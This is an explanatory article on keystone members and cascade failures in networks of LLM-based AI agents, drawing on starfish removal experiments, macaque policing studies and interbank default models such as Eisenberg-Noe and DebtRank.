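# Keystone agents and cascade failure in networks of AI agents

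## What are keystone agents and cascade failures?

A keystone agent is a member of a network whose removal or corruption harms the whole network far more than a typical member's would. A cascade is a failure that spreads because each affected member makes others more likely to fail. Biologists have looked for keystone members in animal groups, and economists have studied cascades among banks. Both ideas matter for artificial intelligence now that companies run teams of AI systems that hand work to one another. They raise the question of whether a whole team is in danger when a few members stop working or start to produce false results, or when a fault appears in a model that many members share.

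### AI agents and how they connect

Each of these AI agents is built around a large language model, a neural network that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a sequence of words and can therefore follow instructions and write answers. On its own, the model only produces text. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe an agent as such a model plus the software around it. The software turns the model's text into actions, such as a database query, feeds the results back to the model as text, and keeps a memory of earlier steps. The agent runs in a loop in which the model writes a plan, the software carries out an action, and the model receives the result and writes the next step. Many agents that do quite different jobs run on the same foundation model, a large trained model that developers can adapt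 to many uses.

When two agents work together, one's output becomes part of the other's input. This output may contain a figure, a document or an instruction, and the receiving agent often has little other information to use.

Take a team of five agents that restocks a shop every week. The collector gathers the sales figures. The forecaster uses them to predict next week's demand, and the planner works out what to reorder. The buyer drafts the orders, and the checker compares them with the plan before it releases them to suppliers. The simplest way to arrange the team is a chain:

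collector → forecaster → planner → buyer → checker

Each arrow runs from a sender to a receiver, and the pattern of arrows is the network's topology. The same five agents could instead form a star, with the planner as the hub. The planner would send each of the other four a job and receive the result, and those four would never write to one another. Reid and colleagues give the example of a research project in which one agent hands out the literature search, the summaries and the programming. They warn that the central agent's weaknesses can hold back the entire system, because the other agents generally do not see the full task and so cannot notice that the hub has divided it badly.

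In a mesh, every agent can message every other agent. This suits open-ended problems where agents with different specialities need to share what they find, such as working out why infrastructure failed. Larger systems often mix these patterns. A company's personnel, finance and IT agents may work separately most of the time and exchange messages only when, for example, a new employee needs a salary and a computer account.

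### Removal, corruption and common-mode failure

The shop's suppliers might receive no correct order one week for several quite different reasons.

Removal means a member stops taking part, so the others lose whatever it did for them. If the collector halts because its password for the sales database has expired, the forecaster has no figures, the planner has no forecast, and work stops all the way down the chain.

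Corruption means a member keeps taking part but passes on false or harmful output. The forecaster might treat a one-off holiday rush as the normal level of sales. The planner then reorders for a second rush, the buyer drafts the orders, and the checker finds that the orders match the plan and releases them. Every agent after the forecaster has done its job correctly, but with bad information. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that some network structures may also help spread errors that a malicious agent introduces on purpose.

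Reid and colleagues describe a similar case at a manufacturer. A forecasting agent that handles complicated market data well misreads a simple bar chart, reading 10,500 units as 105,000. The purchasing agent then places rush orders for materials based on the inflated number, at extra cost. They argue that a human colleague might have questioned the figure, whereas an agent typically treats what it receives as valid. Because the case is invented, it illustrates how a cascade can happen but is not evidence of how often real ones do.

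In a common-mode failure, several agents fail at once because they depend on the same thing, without passing the fault to one another. Suppose all five agents run on one foundation model, and its developer releases an update that reads the date 3/4 as 4 March when the shop means 3 April. The forecaster, the buyer and the checker all make the same mistake on the same morning, and the checker can't catch it because it has the same fault. Reid and colleagues call this "monoculture collapse". Hammond and colleagues consider a model that powers many agents to be a critical node in the network, though a diagram of which agents message each other would leave it out.

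Removal and corruption can each start a cascade. Common-mode failure is not itself a cascade, although each agent it affects may start one. Cascades and common-mode failures need different repairs. Cutting the forecaster off from the rest of the team stops a bad forecast from spreading but doesn't fix the misread dates. Removal also tends to be easier to notice than corruption, since a missing message leaves a gap and a false one can look like any other.

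### From starfish to individual animals

The term "keystone" comes from ecology, and traces back to an experiment at Mukkaw Bay in Washington State that the zoologist Robert Paine (1966) described in *Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity*. From June 1963 he kept a piece of shoreline about eight metres long and two metres high free of the starfish *Pisaster ochraceus*, the top predator there, and left the area next to it alone for comparison. By September barnacles occupied 60 to 80 per cent of the available space. By the following June, mussels and goose barnacles were crowding out those barnacles. The number of species in the cleared area fell from 15 to eight, while the area next to it looked the same.

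Removing the starfish also harmed species that it did not eat. A sponge and the sea slug that fed on it lost their place on the rock, and anemones became scarcer. All of them had depended on the starfish indirectly, because it ate the animals that would otherwise have filled the space. No other predator took over the starfish's role. Predatory snails became 10 to 20 times as dense in the cleared area, with no apparent effect on diversity. Paine explained that a snail can bore into only one barnacle at a time, whereas a starfish removes 20 to 60 together.

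Paine introduced the word "keystone" in a short note in 1969. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker, in *The keystone species concept*, quote his remark that keystone species "may be unimportant as energy transformers", so from the start the term referred to influence rather than bulk. A conference in Hilo, Hawaii, in December 1994 defined a keystone species as one whose impact on its community is large, and much larger than its abundance would suggest. The participants also worked on a measure called community importance, which is roughly the fraction of some trait (such as the number of species) that a community loses when it loses the species, divided by the species' share of the community.

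The same arithmetic works for the five agents, each of which makes up one fifth of the team. If losing the buyer removes a fifth of the value of the team's work, the buyer scores one because its effect matches its share of the team, while a collector whose loss removes all the value scores five. The threshold for a keystone is a matter of judgment, and ecologists have never agreed on one. That may be partly why the label has spread widely. Shukla, Gaynor and colleagues (2023), in *The diversity of animals identified as keystone species*, found 230 animal species that researchers had described as keystones.

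Some criticisms of Paine's experiment also apply directly to AI agents. Cottee-Jones and Whittaker object that he used a single site, did not repeat the experiment, and removed no species other than the starfish. Without removing other species for comparison, he could not show how much worse it was to lose the starfish than an ordinary species. They add that later experiments in Oregon found an important role for the starfish only on shores exposed to waves, so a species can be a keystone in one place and not in another.

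The choice of what to count matters even more. Lafferty and Suchanek (2016), in *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment*, stress that Paine counted only species attached directly to the rock. The mussel beds that spread without starfish shelter more than 300 species, compared with about 45 in the whole community where starfish keep the mussels down. Removing the starfish therefore nearly halved diversity by Paine's count but increased it several times over by the wider count. Similarly, a claim that an AI agent is a keystone needs a stated measure of harm, such as the share of tasks the team completes correctly, and a comparison with the effects of removing other agents.

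In 2014, Modlmeier and colleagues extended the idea from species to individual animals in *The keystone individual concept*. A keystone individual has a disproportionately large effect on the other members of its group, or on how the group behaves. Biologists often cite the oldest female in a group of African elephants. In some macaque groups, a few powerful animals play this role by breaking up fights between others. More recently, LaBarge, Krofel and colleagues suggested in *Keystone individuals* that a large predator's personality may influence how it affects a whole ecosystem. They propose a method for testing this but don't yet have results.

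McMaster University's *Research Integrity* summary reports findings of research misconduct against Jonathan Pruitt, one of Modlmeier's co-authors. The papers it covers include a 2016 study of keystone individuals, which is therefore not evidence that such individuals exist. The definition is still usable because it does not depend on that study.

### Why the most connected agent may not be the keystone

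The term "keystone" describes an agent's effect on the network, so counting connections is not enough to identify keystone agents. Connections show an agent's position, which can be read from a diagram of the network. To learn its effect, someone has to remove or corrupt the agent, in reality or in a simulation, and measure what happens.

In the chain above, each agent is a node and each arrow is a directed edge. An agent's in-degree is the number of agents it receives from, and its out-degree is the number it sends to. The planner has an in-degree and an out-degree of one. The collector has an in-degree of zero because no other agent writes to it.

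Betweenness is how often a member lies on the shortest paths between other members. The chain has six routes between agents other than the planner, and four of them pass through the planner, namely those from the collector or the forecaster to the buyer or the checker. The collector is at one end of the chain, so it lies on no route between other agents. The giant component is the largest set of connected members, ignoring the direction of the arrows. It contains all five agents in the intact chain, but removing the planner splits the chain into two pairs and shrinks the giant component to two agents.

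The planner's position changes a good deal when the team moves to a star or a mesh:

| | Chain | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrows in the whole network | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Planner's in-degree and out-degree | 1 and 1 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| Routes between other agents that run through the planner | 4 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Giant component after the planner's removal | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Other agents that the planner's output can reach | 2 | 4 | 4 |

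The planner has the same number of connections in the star and the mesh. Removing it isolates the other four agents in the star, but in the mesh they can still communicate, so the mesh looks safer if the planner fails. The mesh has no such advantage if the planner is corrupted, because a false message from it can reach every other agent in either arrangement, though they may not act on it.

Even in the chain, which agent matters most depends on the kind of failure. The planner has the highest betweenness, and removing it breaks up the network the most. But a false figure from the planner can reach only the buyer and the checker, while one from the collector, which has a betweenness of zero, can reach all four other agents.

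In the mesh, all five agents occupy identical positions, so counting arrows cannot distinguish them. But if only the collector can open the sales database, losing the collector still ends the work. In a star, the hub has the most connections, but it is not a keystone if it merely forwards messages and the software can restart it within seconds. Hammond and colleagues note that, similarly, the power lines most likely to bring down an electricity grid are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded.

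Position still matters because it can magnify an effect that has another source. *Social structure modulates the evolutionary consequences of social plasticity* reports simulations of animals that adjust their behaviour to the average of their companions. The individuals with the most extreme traits changed the others most because they shifted that average furthest, and denser connections within the group strengthened their influence.

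## What happens to a primate group when key members are removed?

Keepers can test whether a monkey is a keystone by removing it from a captive group for a day. Groups also sometimes lose members to illness or death. The most careful study of such removals involves monkeys that act as police.

### How policing stops a fight

In policing, a powerful group member steps in and ends a fight between two others. *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees* uses the term only for interventions that favour neither fighter, so taking sides and punishing a wrongdoer do not count as policing.

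Some pigtailed macaques, monkeys from southeast Asia, can police fights because others have already accepted their higher standing. A monkey signals this acceptance by silently baring its teeth, and within any pair only one of the two ever gives the signal. A few monkeys receive far more of these signals than the rest. Biologists say these monkeys have high social power, meaning the group broadly agrees they could win a fight. When two others start fighting, one of these monkeys may walk over and threaten them mildly. Scientific American's *Monkey Police Provide Social Stability* describes powerful monkeys standing between the fighters, occasionally without threatening them. The fighters are unlikely to attack such a powerful monkey, so it can intervene at little risk to itself.

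Stopping a fight early also keeps other monkeys out of it. *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (Flack, Girvan and colleagues, 2006) describes how a fight can spread along friendships in a small cascade. If X attacks A, B may support A, and C may support B. The same friendships can spread good behaviour, since a monkey that has just been groomed may groom a third monkey.

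Policing may be harder to distinguish from taking sides in rhesus macaques, a more aggressive relative. Beisner and McCowan (2013), in *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, propose that some side-taking also keeps the peace, such as backing a low-ranking animal from another family.

### Shutting the police indoors

Flack, Krakauer and de Waal (2005), in *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies*, studied 84 pigtailed macaques in an outdoor compound in Georgia, in the United States. Three of the group's four adult males and its top-ranking female averaged 34.5 effective policing interventions each, compared with 5.8 for the other 44 adults and near-adults.

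The researchers shut the three males indoors for ten hours on one randomly chosen day every two weeks, for 20 weeks in 1998. The males could still see and hear the group but had very little physical contact with it. Observers waited two hours for the disturbance to pass, then recorded the group's behaviour for the remaining eight. They compared 78 hours without the males with 156 hours on ordinary days. The researchers left the top female in place because removing her might have started a struggle over rank among the females, which would have confused the results.

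| | Males present | Males indoors |
|---|---|---|
| Fights per hour in the whole group | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Intensity of aggression by monkeys intervening in a fight (researchers' scale) | 3.13 | 3.57 |
| Rate of joining another monkey's attack | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Share of fights followed by friendly contact | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Rate of receiving grooming | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The first row, total fights divided by hours of observation, shows that the rate of fighting hardly changed. But biting increased, and monkeys joined each other's attacks about twice as often. Fewer fights ended in reconciliation. The monkeys also played less, although they sat near each other slightly more.

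No other monkey clearly took over the policing, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on aggression. Twenty monkeys increased the share of their interventions that were impartial and only eight reduced it, a difference that fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The males were also away for only a day at a time, so a successor had little opportunity to emerge.

Flack and colleagues checked whether the extra aggression came from monkeys competing for the vacant top ranks. If so, low-ranking monkeys should have attacked their superiors more often, but they did so less often. Late in the study, vets permanently removed a sick, very low-ranking female, which gave the researchers a kind of comparison that Paine's starfish experiment lacked. Her absence did not increase aggression or reduce reconciliation.

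This comparison is useful, but it sets one low-ranking female against three large, high-ranking males, so it cannot fully separate the loss of policing from the loss of powerful males in general. The strongest argument that policing mattered is that the three males were not exceptional in most other ways, such as how much grooming they received. The experiment also covered only one group, and another might react differently. Its statistics treat 45 monkeys as the sample, but they lived together and fought each other, so they don't provide 45 independent tests.

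### Deleting an animal is not the same as removing it

In their 2006 paper, Flack and colleagues used the same removals to study the effect on the group's friendships. They drew networks of who groomed, played with, touched or sat near whom, and made three versions of each. The first included everyone on ordinary days. The second used the same data with the three males and their ties deleted. The third used data from the days when the males were indoors.

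Neither the second version nor the third contains the males, so any difference between them must come from a change in how the remaining monkeys behaved. On the days without policing, these monkeys had significantly fewer grooming and play partners. They could reach fewer others within two steps in the grooming network, and they kept more to partners with a similar number of ties. The number of partners they touched or sat near did not change significantly. Flack and colleagues suggest that monkeys take fewer social risks when nobody is there to stop a fight from spreading.

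The males did not stand out as bridges between separate parts of the group. A monkey's betweenness in the grooming network had no detectable correlation with the number of submission signals it received (p = 0.88). A grooming diagram alone would therefore have given little reason to choose these three males as keystones, and it did not show the job through which they affected the group.

This is a problem for studies that remove animals only on a computer. In *Social Structure of a Semi-Free Ranging Group of Mandrills*, Bret, Sueur and colleagues (2013) recorded which mandrills touched each other in a forested enclosure in Gabon. Their network contained 18 animals and 25 of the 153 possible ties. They deleted the most central animals one after another and compared the result with ten rounds of random deletions. Deleting the two most central females split the network into small subgroups and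 lengthened the longest route across it.

One of these females had only four contacts, fewer than two other females with lower betweenness, so counting contacts alone would not have identified her. However, three mandrills had no recorded ties even before the deletions, and the networks from the first and second halves of the study were only weakly correlated (0.249, where 1 would be a perfect match). More observation might have revealed further ties and different central animals. The simulation also leaves the ties among survivors unchanged, whereas real mandrills might find new partners or, like the macaques, withdraw from some of their old ones.

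### Who polices well in rhesus groups

Betweenness did matter in a larger study of rhesus macaques. In *Network Stability Is a Balancing Act of Personality, Power, and Conflict Dynamics*, McCowan, Beisner and colleagues (2011) observed seven groups, totaling 1,152 animals, at the California National Primate Research Center for about 1,400 hours in 2008 and 2009. They scored each monkey's success by multiplying the number of fights it ended by the share of its interventions that worked.

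Monkeys with more social power and those with higher betweenness in the grooming network scored higher at intervening in fights. Males did better than females. Personality also mattered among the high-ranking animals. Excitable monkeys received many signals of submission, perhaps because others feared a sudden attack, but this power hardly helped them end fights. The best interveners were powerful males that observers rated as calm and tolerant.

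McCowan and colleagues did not remove any of these monkeys, so they could not show that a well-connected groomer holds a group together. A monkey's power may partly explain its high betweenness because, as they point out, staying close to a powerful monkey offers protection, which makes it an attractive grooming partner.

Groups with more successful intervention had fewer wounds that needed hospital treatment and fewer animals that staff had to remove permanently. The number of these wounds ranged from 19 to 289 per group. The rate of physical attacks did not predict wounding, which fits the Georgia experiment, where fights became worse without becoming much more common.

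However, the comparison covers only seven groups, too few to separate the effect of policing from other important differences between them. For example, the number of females per unrelated male ranged from about three to 41, and groups with a higher ratio had more wounds. Fights may also be easier to stop in a group that is already calm. McCowan and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for the link between intervention and wounds, but their model treats wounds as independent events. One large brawl can injure many monkeys at once, so the result is probably less certain than the p-value suggests.

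### Two groups that lost their alpha females

Sometimes a group of rhesus macaques breaks down completely. Females stay in the group where they were born and inherit their rank from their mothers, so whole families outrank others. Relatives defend their family's position by helping each other in fights. In an overthrow, the monkeys stop respecting this order and severe violence breaks out, often against the ruling family.

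*Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks* (Beisner, Jackson and colleagues, 2011) describes two overthrows at the California centre. In one group, the overthrow came four days after staff removed the alpha female to treat an eye infection. The other group broke down ten days after the alpha female left because of pregnancy complications.

Beisner and colleagues think that losing one female is only the "final push" to a group whose families have already fragmented over several years. While a mother is alive, she connects her daughters, who groom each other and fight on the same side. After she dies, the daughters' descendants become more and more distantly related. They groom each other less and fight each other more, so the family has fewer reliable allies. If the alpha female then disappears, rival families have an opportunity to attack.

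The study tested the first part of this account on 48 families in seven groups, using the average relatedness within each family. Relatedness is 0.5 for a mother and daughter and lower for more distant relatives. The model predicts that the grooming network of the least related family (0.08) would divide into about four clusters, and that of the most related family (0.39) into about two. It also predicts that 12.2 per cent of the least related family's fights would be between relatives, compared with 1 per cent for the most related family. Families whose oldest shared ancestor was still present also had fewer wounds, about 7.3 compared with 12.9 when she was absent.

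Contrary to what Beisner and colleagues expected, the presence or absence of this ancestor did not significantly affect the number of clusters in the grooming network. They conclude that losing her does not by itself divide a family, and that keeping her cannot reunite one that has already drifted apart.

The evidence that removing the alpha female triggered the overthrows is weaker. The first group fits well, because its ruling family had the lowest relatedness in the study, at 0.08. The second group's ruling family had a relatedness of 0.14, which is below the study average of 0.18 but not unusual. Two cases are also too few to show how often a group survives the loss of its alpha female. Breakdowns are not rare in captivity. *Connections Matter* describes a comparison of seven captive rhesus groups, three of which had to be disbanded after severe and widespread injuries. Some overthrows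 could therefore follow a removal by coincidence, although these two came only four and ten days after the removals, which makes coincidence less likely.

Captivity probably affects how such a crisis ends. Wild monkeys can flee or form a new group, while those in a half-acre enclosure have to stay near their attackers. So losing the same members might split a wild group but lead to a violent overthrow in a captive one.

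At the California centre, a team of vets, researchers and behaviour specialists now considers the effect on the whole group before permanently relocating a monkey, according to *Shared Accountability Shaping the Destinies of Individual and Groups of Nonhuman Primates* (Pomerantz and Timmel, 2024). Hospital staff also alert the behaviour specialists whenever a top-ranking animal comes in. The centre uses grooming networks to help judge which animals are important to the group, assuming that losing one with many partners will affect the group more than losing one with few. The Georgia experiment suggests that this is a reasonable start but could overlook a monkey whose importance comes from policing.

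### A matriarch who was not the alpha

Many old females are also alphas, so when one is removed, it is hard to tell whether the effects on the group come from losing her rank or her family ties. *Matrilineal Behavioral and Physiological Changes following the Removal of a Non-Alpha Matriarch* (Wooddell, Kaburu and colleagues, 2016) describes a case that partly separates the two. In September 2014, staff at a field station in Maryland removed H1, an 18-year-old female rhesus macaque, because of a chronic illness. She was not among the three highest-ranking females, but she had seven offspring in the group. Her younger sisters were the top two females, and two of her sons ranked second and third among the males.

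The study's instability index measures how often animals change rank, relative to the number present, and usually falls between 0 and 0.5. In H1's family, it rose from 0.039 in the three months before her removal to 0.128 in the three months after. In the group's other two families combined, it barely changed, from 0.017 to 0.018.

Her relatives also started more aggressive encounters and spent more time looking around. Unlike the pigtailed macaques, they groomed each other more, which may have helped calm them. The average number of times the high-ranking members of her family chased and attacked others rose from 0.67 to 7.60. But average levels of the stress hormone cortisol in the monkeys' hair did not change significantly.

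The group did not collapse, and the disturbance stayed largely within H1's family. Incidents that caused visible injury fell from nine to six across the whole group, but all six were in H1's family, compared with four of the earlier nine. So a female can be very important to her relatives without being a keystone for the whole group.

This is still a single removal, and H1 left in the middle of the breeding season, when competition tends to increase. The other families lived through the same season without a similar change, but they included only 20 adults, and observers followed just five of them closely. H1's family had also gone through an internal overthrow less than a year earlier. Wooddell and colleagues suggest that H1 may have been limiting the resulting tension, perhaps by policing, but they had no data on her interventions to test this.

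### When wild chimpanzee groups split

Chimpanzee groups regularly divide into small parties that meet again later, but they almost never split permanently. One apparent permanent split occurred in the 1970s at Gombe in Tanzania, where Jane Goodall was studying them. Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'* reports that males of one new group killed all six males and one adult female of the other over four years. According to Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'*, several males that had linked different parts of the community died before the split. New alpha males had also taken over, and competition for mates had increased. Some primatologists doubt that the split was natural because researchers at Gombe often gave the chimpanzees bananas.

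A better-documented case comes from Ngogo in Uganda, where nobody fed the animals. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel et al., 2026) follows the breakup of the largest known chimpanzee community, which had nearly 200 members. For years it contained two loose clusters, the Western and the Central, and about 29 per cent of the animals switched between them each year. *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (Sciency Thoughts, 2026) summarises the study in detail and describes what happened next.

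In 2014, five adult males and one adult female in the world's largest known chimpanzee community died, possibly from disease. The alpha male changed in 2015. That June, chimpanzees from the Western cluster ran from those in the Central cluster instead of joining them as usual, and the two clusters avoided each other for six weeks. In January 2017, a respiratory epidemic killed 25 chimpanzees, including one of the last Western males with ties to the Central cluster. By 2018, the two clusters had separated completely. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) reports that the Western group made seven attacks on adult males and 17 on infants between 2018 and 2024.

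The order of events is consistent with the loss of bridging males weakening the community, but it doesn't show that this loss caused the split. A cluster of only future Western males had already appeared in 2014, the year of the first deaths. The community was also exceptionally large, which may have made it hard for males to maintain so many relationships and increased competition for food and mates. According to the University of Oxford's account of the study, it remains unclear how much each factor contributed. Groups of other primates can split without losing a key individual. *Social patterns underlying a new group formation in olive baboons* links many splits to competition over food, often after grooming has become more cliquish.

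Severe breakdown can happen without cages or feeding by humans, as it did at Ngogo, but the Ngogo case lacks a comparison with similar communities that lost bridging males and stayed together. The Georgia experiment had a better comparison and provides the firmest evidence that removing particular animals can cause harm, but each removal lasted only ten hours. Flack and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not establish whether a longer absence would have led the macaques to adjust, settle into a different social order or split up.

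## How does one bank's failure spread to other banks?

Contracts between banks state who owes how much to whom, so losses are easier to trace than in a macaque group, where nobody can measure what each animal loses when a policing male disappears. Economists can therefore calculate how one bank's failure affects the others and see how much the result depends on their assumptions.

A bank's assets include its loans to other banks, and its debts include customers' deposits and money it has borrowed from other banks. Its equity is what would remain for its shareholders if it sold all its assets and paid all its debts. Losses reduce equity first. If they exceed it, the bank can't repay its debts in full, and most models treat it as having defaulted. Its creditors, including the banks that lent to it, then lose money, and those banks may default too.

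### Working out who can pay

If A owes B, B owes C and C owes A, each bank's ability to pay depends on the others. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, solved this problem by determining all the payments together. Under their rule, no bank pays more than it has, and shareholders keep nothing until the bank has paid its debts. A bank that can't pay in full gives each creditor the same fraction of what it owes. As a formula:

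pᵢ = min( dᵢ , eᵢ + Σⱼ sⱼᵢ pⱼ )

Here pᵢ is the total that bank i pays, dᵢ is its total debt, eᵢ is the value of its assets outside the network, and sⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debt owed to bank i. The sum is therefore what bank i receives from other banks. Bank i pays its debts in full if it can, and otherwise pays everything it has.

Take three invented banks. A owes B 60 and C 40, B owes C 70, and C owes its depositors 75.

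| | Outside assets | Claims on other banks | Debts | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 110 | 75 | 45 |

A now loses 60 of its outside assets, which leaves it with 50 to meet debts of 100. It pays half of each debt, so B receives 30 and C receives 20. B then has 50, including its own 20, but owes C 70, so it also defaults and gives C all 50. C ends up with 80, made up of 10 of its own, 20 from A and 50 from B. It pays its depositors in full and survives, but its equity has fallen from 45 to 5.

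These debts run in one direction, so a single pass from A to C is enough to calculate every payment. For networks with loops, Eisenberg and Noe's algorithm starts with every bank paying in full. It then finds the banks that could not, recalculates the payments, and repeats these steps until no new banks default.

Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists, and that under mild conditions there is only one. There can be more than one if the banks' only assets are claims on each other. For example, if two such banks owe each other 50, they could both pay 50 or both pay nothing, and either would satisfy the formula. A later paper with the same main title, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), adopts the convention that nobody pays when nobody has outside assets, and proves that every system then has exactly one solution.

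### The loss moves but does not grow

In the example, A loses 10 of equity, B loses 10 and C loses 40, which add up to the original loss of 60. Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico (2016), in *Rethinking Financial Contagion*, prove that Eisenberg and Noe's rule always conserves losses in this way, as long as the total includes losses to depositors and other outside creditors. If A had lost 70, C would have failed too and its depositors would have lost 5, bringing the total losses to 70.

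If the three banks merged, the combined bank would have outside assets of 140, deposits of 75 and equity of 65, so a loss of 60 would again leave equity of 5. The pattern of loans determines who bears the loss but doesn't change its size, whereas a false figure from an AI agent can reach every recipient in full.

Conservation also limits how much loss can spread. A's own equity absorbs the first 10 of its loss, so at most 50 can reach its creditors. All of A's creditors are banks, so the full 50 reaches B and C. If A had owed half its debt to depositors, other banks would have lost at most 25.

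This result relies on the generous assumptions that someone knows every bank's accounts, that all the banks accept the calculated payments, and that a failing bank can sell its assets immediately at full value. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy in 2008, other institutions did not know how much of their money they would recover. Visentin and colleagues argue that the rule is a good way to settle debts but unsuitable for testing how banks would cope with a crisis.

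### When bankruptcy destroys value

Rogers and Veraart extended the rule in 2013 to include the costs of bankruptcy. *Network models of financial systemic risk* (Caccioli, Barucca and Kobayashi, 2017) explains that a failing bank may have to sell assets quickly at a low price, or accept less than the full value of its loans to get the money early. The extension therefore reduces the value of a defaulting bank's outside assets by one factor and the value of its claims on other banks by another.

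Suppose each default destroys 20 per cent of the defaulting bank's assets, including what other banks have paid it. After its initial loss, A has 50 but can distribute only 40, giving 24 to B and 16 to C. B then has 44 and also defaults, so it can pay C only 35.2. C has 61.2 (10 of its own, 16 from A and 35.2 from B) but owes depositors 75, so it fails too.

C's bankruptcy destroys another 20 per cent, leaving its depositors with 48.96 and a loss of 26.04. Shareholders in the three banks lose all 65 of their equity. Total losses are therefore 91.04, the original 60 plus the 31.04 that the bankruptcies destroyed.

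The 20 per cent figure is arbitrary, but C would fail even if each bankruptcy destroyed only slightly more than 5 per cent. Such a small loss is enough because money that passes from A through B to C is reduced by A's bankruptcy and then again by B's.

### DebtRank and losses before default

A loan to a struggling bank is worth less than a loan to a healthy one, even if the struggling bank has not missed a payment. DebtRank, which Stefano Battiston and others introduced in 2012, takes this into account. Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in *DebtRank*, derived the following version from banks' balance sheets:

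hᵢ(t+1) = min( 1, hᵢ(t) + Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ [hⱼ(t) − hⱼ(t−1)] )

The variable hᵢ(t) is the share of its original equity that bank i has lost by step t, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (nothing left). Λᵢⱼ is bank i's loan to bank j divided by bank i's original equity. Each time a borrower loses another 10 per cent of its original equity, the lender reduces the value of its loan by 10 per cent of the original amount. In this version, a bank passes on losses whenever it suffers a new one, whereas in the 2012 version it could do so only once.

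In the three-bank example, B's loan to A is six times B's equity, so Λ for that loan is 6. For C, Λ is 40/45 = 0.89 for its loan to A and 70/45 = 1.56 for its loan to B. A's loss of 60 exceeds its equity, so its fraction of equity lost is 1. At the next step, B's fraction would be 6, but the formula caps it at 1, and C's rises to 0.89. B's failure then adds 1.56 to C's fraction, which also reaches the cap.

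| | Equity A loses | Equity B loses | Equity C loses | Total equity lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenberg-Noe | 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| With 20 per cent bankruptcy costs | 10 | 10 | 45 | 65 |
| DebtRank | 10 | 10 | 45 | 65 |

DebtRank gives this result because it values a loan to a defaulted bank at zero. Under Eisenberg and Noe's rule, C recovers 20 of its 40 from A and 50 of its 70 from B. Under DebtRank, C writes off all 110, more than twice its equity. Battiston, Caldarelli and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging the network*, consider zero recovery realistic in the short run. Creditors may eventually recover some of the money, but valuing a failed bank's assets and negotiating over them takes time.

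Counting losses before default made no difference in this example, because A and B had already defaulted when they passed on their losses, but it matters when the shock is smaller. Suppose A loses only 1, a tenth of its equity. Under Eisenberg and Noe's rule, no other bank loses anything. Under DebtRank, B writes 6 off its loan to A, which is 60 per cent of B's equity. C then writes 4 off its loan to A and 42 off its loan to B, which uses up its equity of 45 and brings the total loss from 1 to 52.

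Real lenders are unlikely to react so strongly to such a small loss. In *Distress propagation in complex networks* (2015), Bardoscia, Caccioli and colleagues point out that under DebtRank even everyday market movements have sizeable effects, while models that count only defaults probably underestimate the danger. They propose replacing h in the sum with h·exp(α(h − 1)), which stays small until a bank has lost much of its equity. Setting α to 0 gives the version of DebtRank above, and a very large α gives a model in which only defaults matter. With α at 2, A's loss of 1 leads to total losses of about 3.8 rather than 52. They did not estimate α for real banks, so how much amplification is realistic remains unclear.

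Losses can also grow when banks lend to each other in a loop. Suppose two banks have each lent the other 1.2 times their own equity. If the first loses 10 per cent of its equity, the second loses 12 per cent, the first then loses another 14.4 per cent, and so on until one defaults. If they had lent 0.8 times their equity, each new loss would be smaller than the last. In larger networks, the equivalent of this ratio is the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of the table of Λ values. When it is above one, at least one bank eventually defaults, however small the initial shock.

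Total losses can be large even when the spectral radius is below one. The loans between A, B and C form no loop, so their spectral radius is zero, yet a loss of 1 became 52 in a single pass.

DebtRank can also help identify keystone banks, by simulating each bank's default in turn and measuring how much equity the others lose. In the example, A's default wipes out the other two banks and B's default wipes out C. C has more than two-thirds of the total equity, but its default harms no other bank because its only creditors are depositors. Size can be a poor guide in larger networks too. Battiston and colleagues found that, among the 30 largest European banks in their sample, the correlation between a bank's assets and the damage its default would cause was only about 0.5.

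### When more connections help, and when they harm

In Allen and Gale's *Financial Contagion* (2000), customers in different regions need their money at different times, so banks hold claims on one another as a kind of insurance. A bank facing many withdrawals can draw on one with cash to spare, but the same claims can spread a small problem in one region to the others. Allen and Gale found that a complete network, in which every bank has claims on every other, is more robust than an incomplete one. *Financial Contagion Revisited* (2017) extends this finding to more general complete networks facing small shocks.

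When a bank fails in a complete network, where every bank owes money to every other, many creditors share the loss. In a ring, where each bank owes all its debt to the next one, a single creditor takes the whole initial loss. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) confirmed that the complete network is the safest for small shocks and the ring is the most fragile, but found that the complete network loses this advantage once shocks are large enough.

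Four identical banks can illustrate the change. Each has outside assets of 60, owes depositors 50, lends 45 to other banks and borrows 45 from them, so its equity is 10. Depositors have first claim on its money, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. The banks could be linked in three ways. In a ring, each bank owes 45 to the next. In a complete network, each owes 15 to each of the other three. In two separate pairs, the banks in each pair owe each other 45.

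| Banks in default after one bank's loss | Ring | Complete network | Two separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 25 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss of 60 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

If the first bank loses 25, its equity absorbs 10 and leaves a shortfall of 15. In the ring, the next bank bears the whole shortfall and defaults, but the one after that loses only 5 and survives. In the complete network, the three creditors lose 5 each and all survive.

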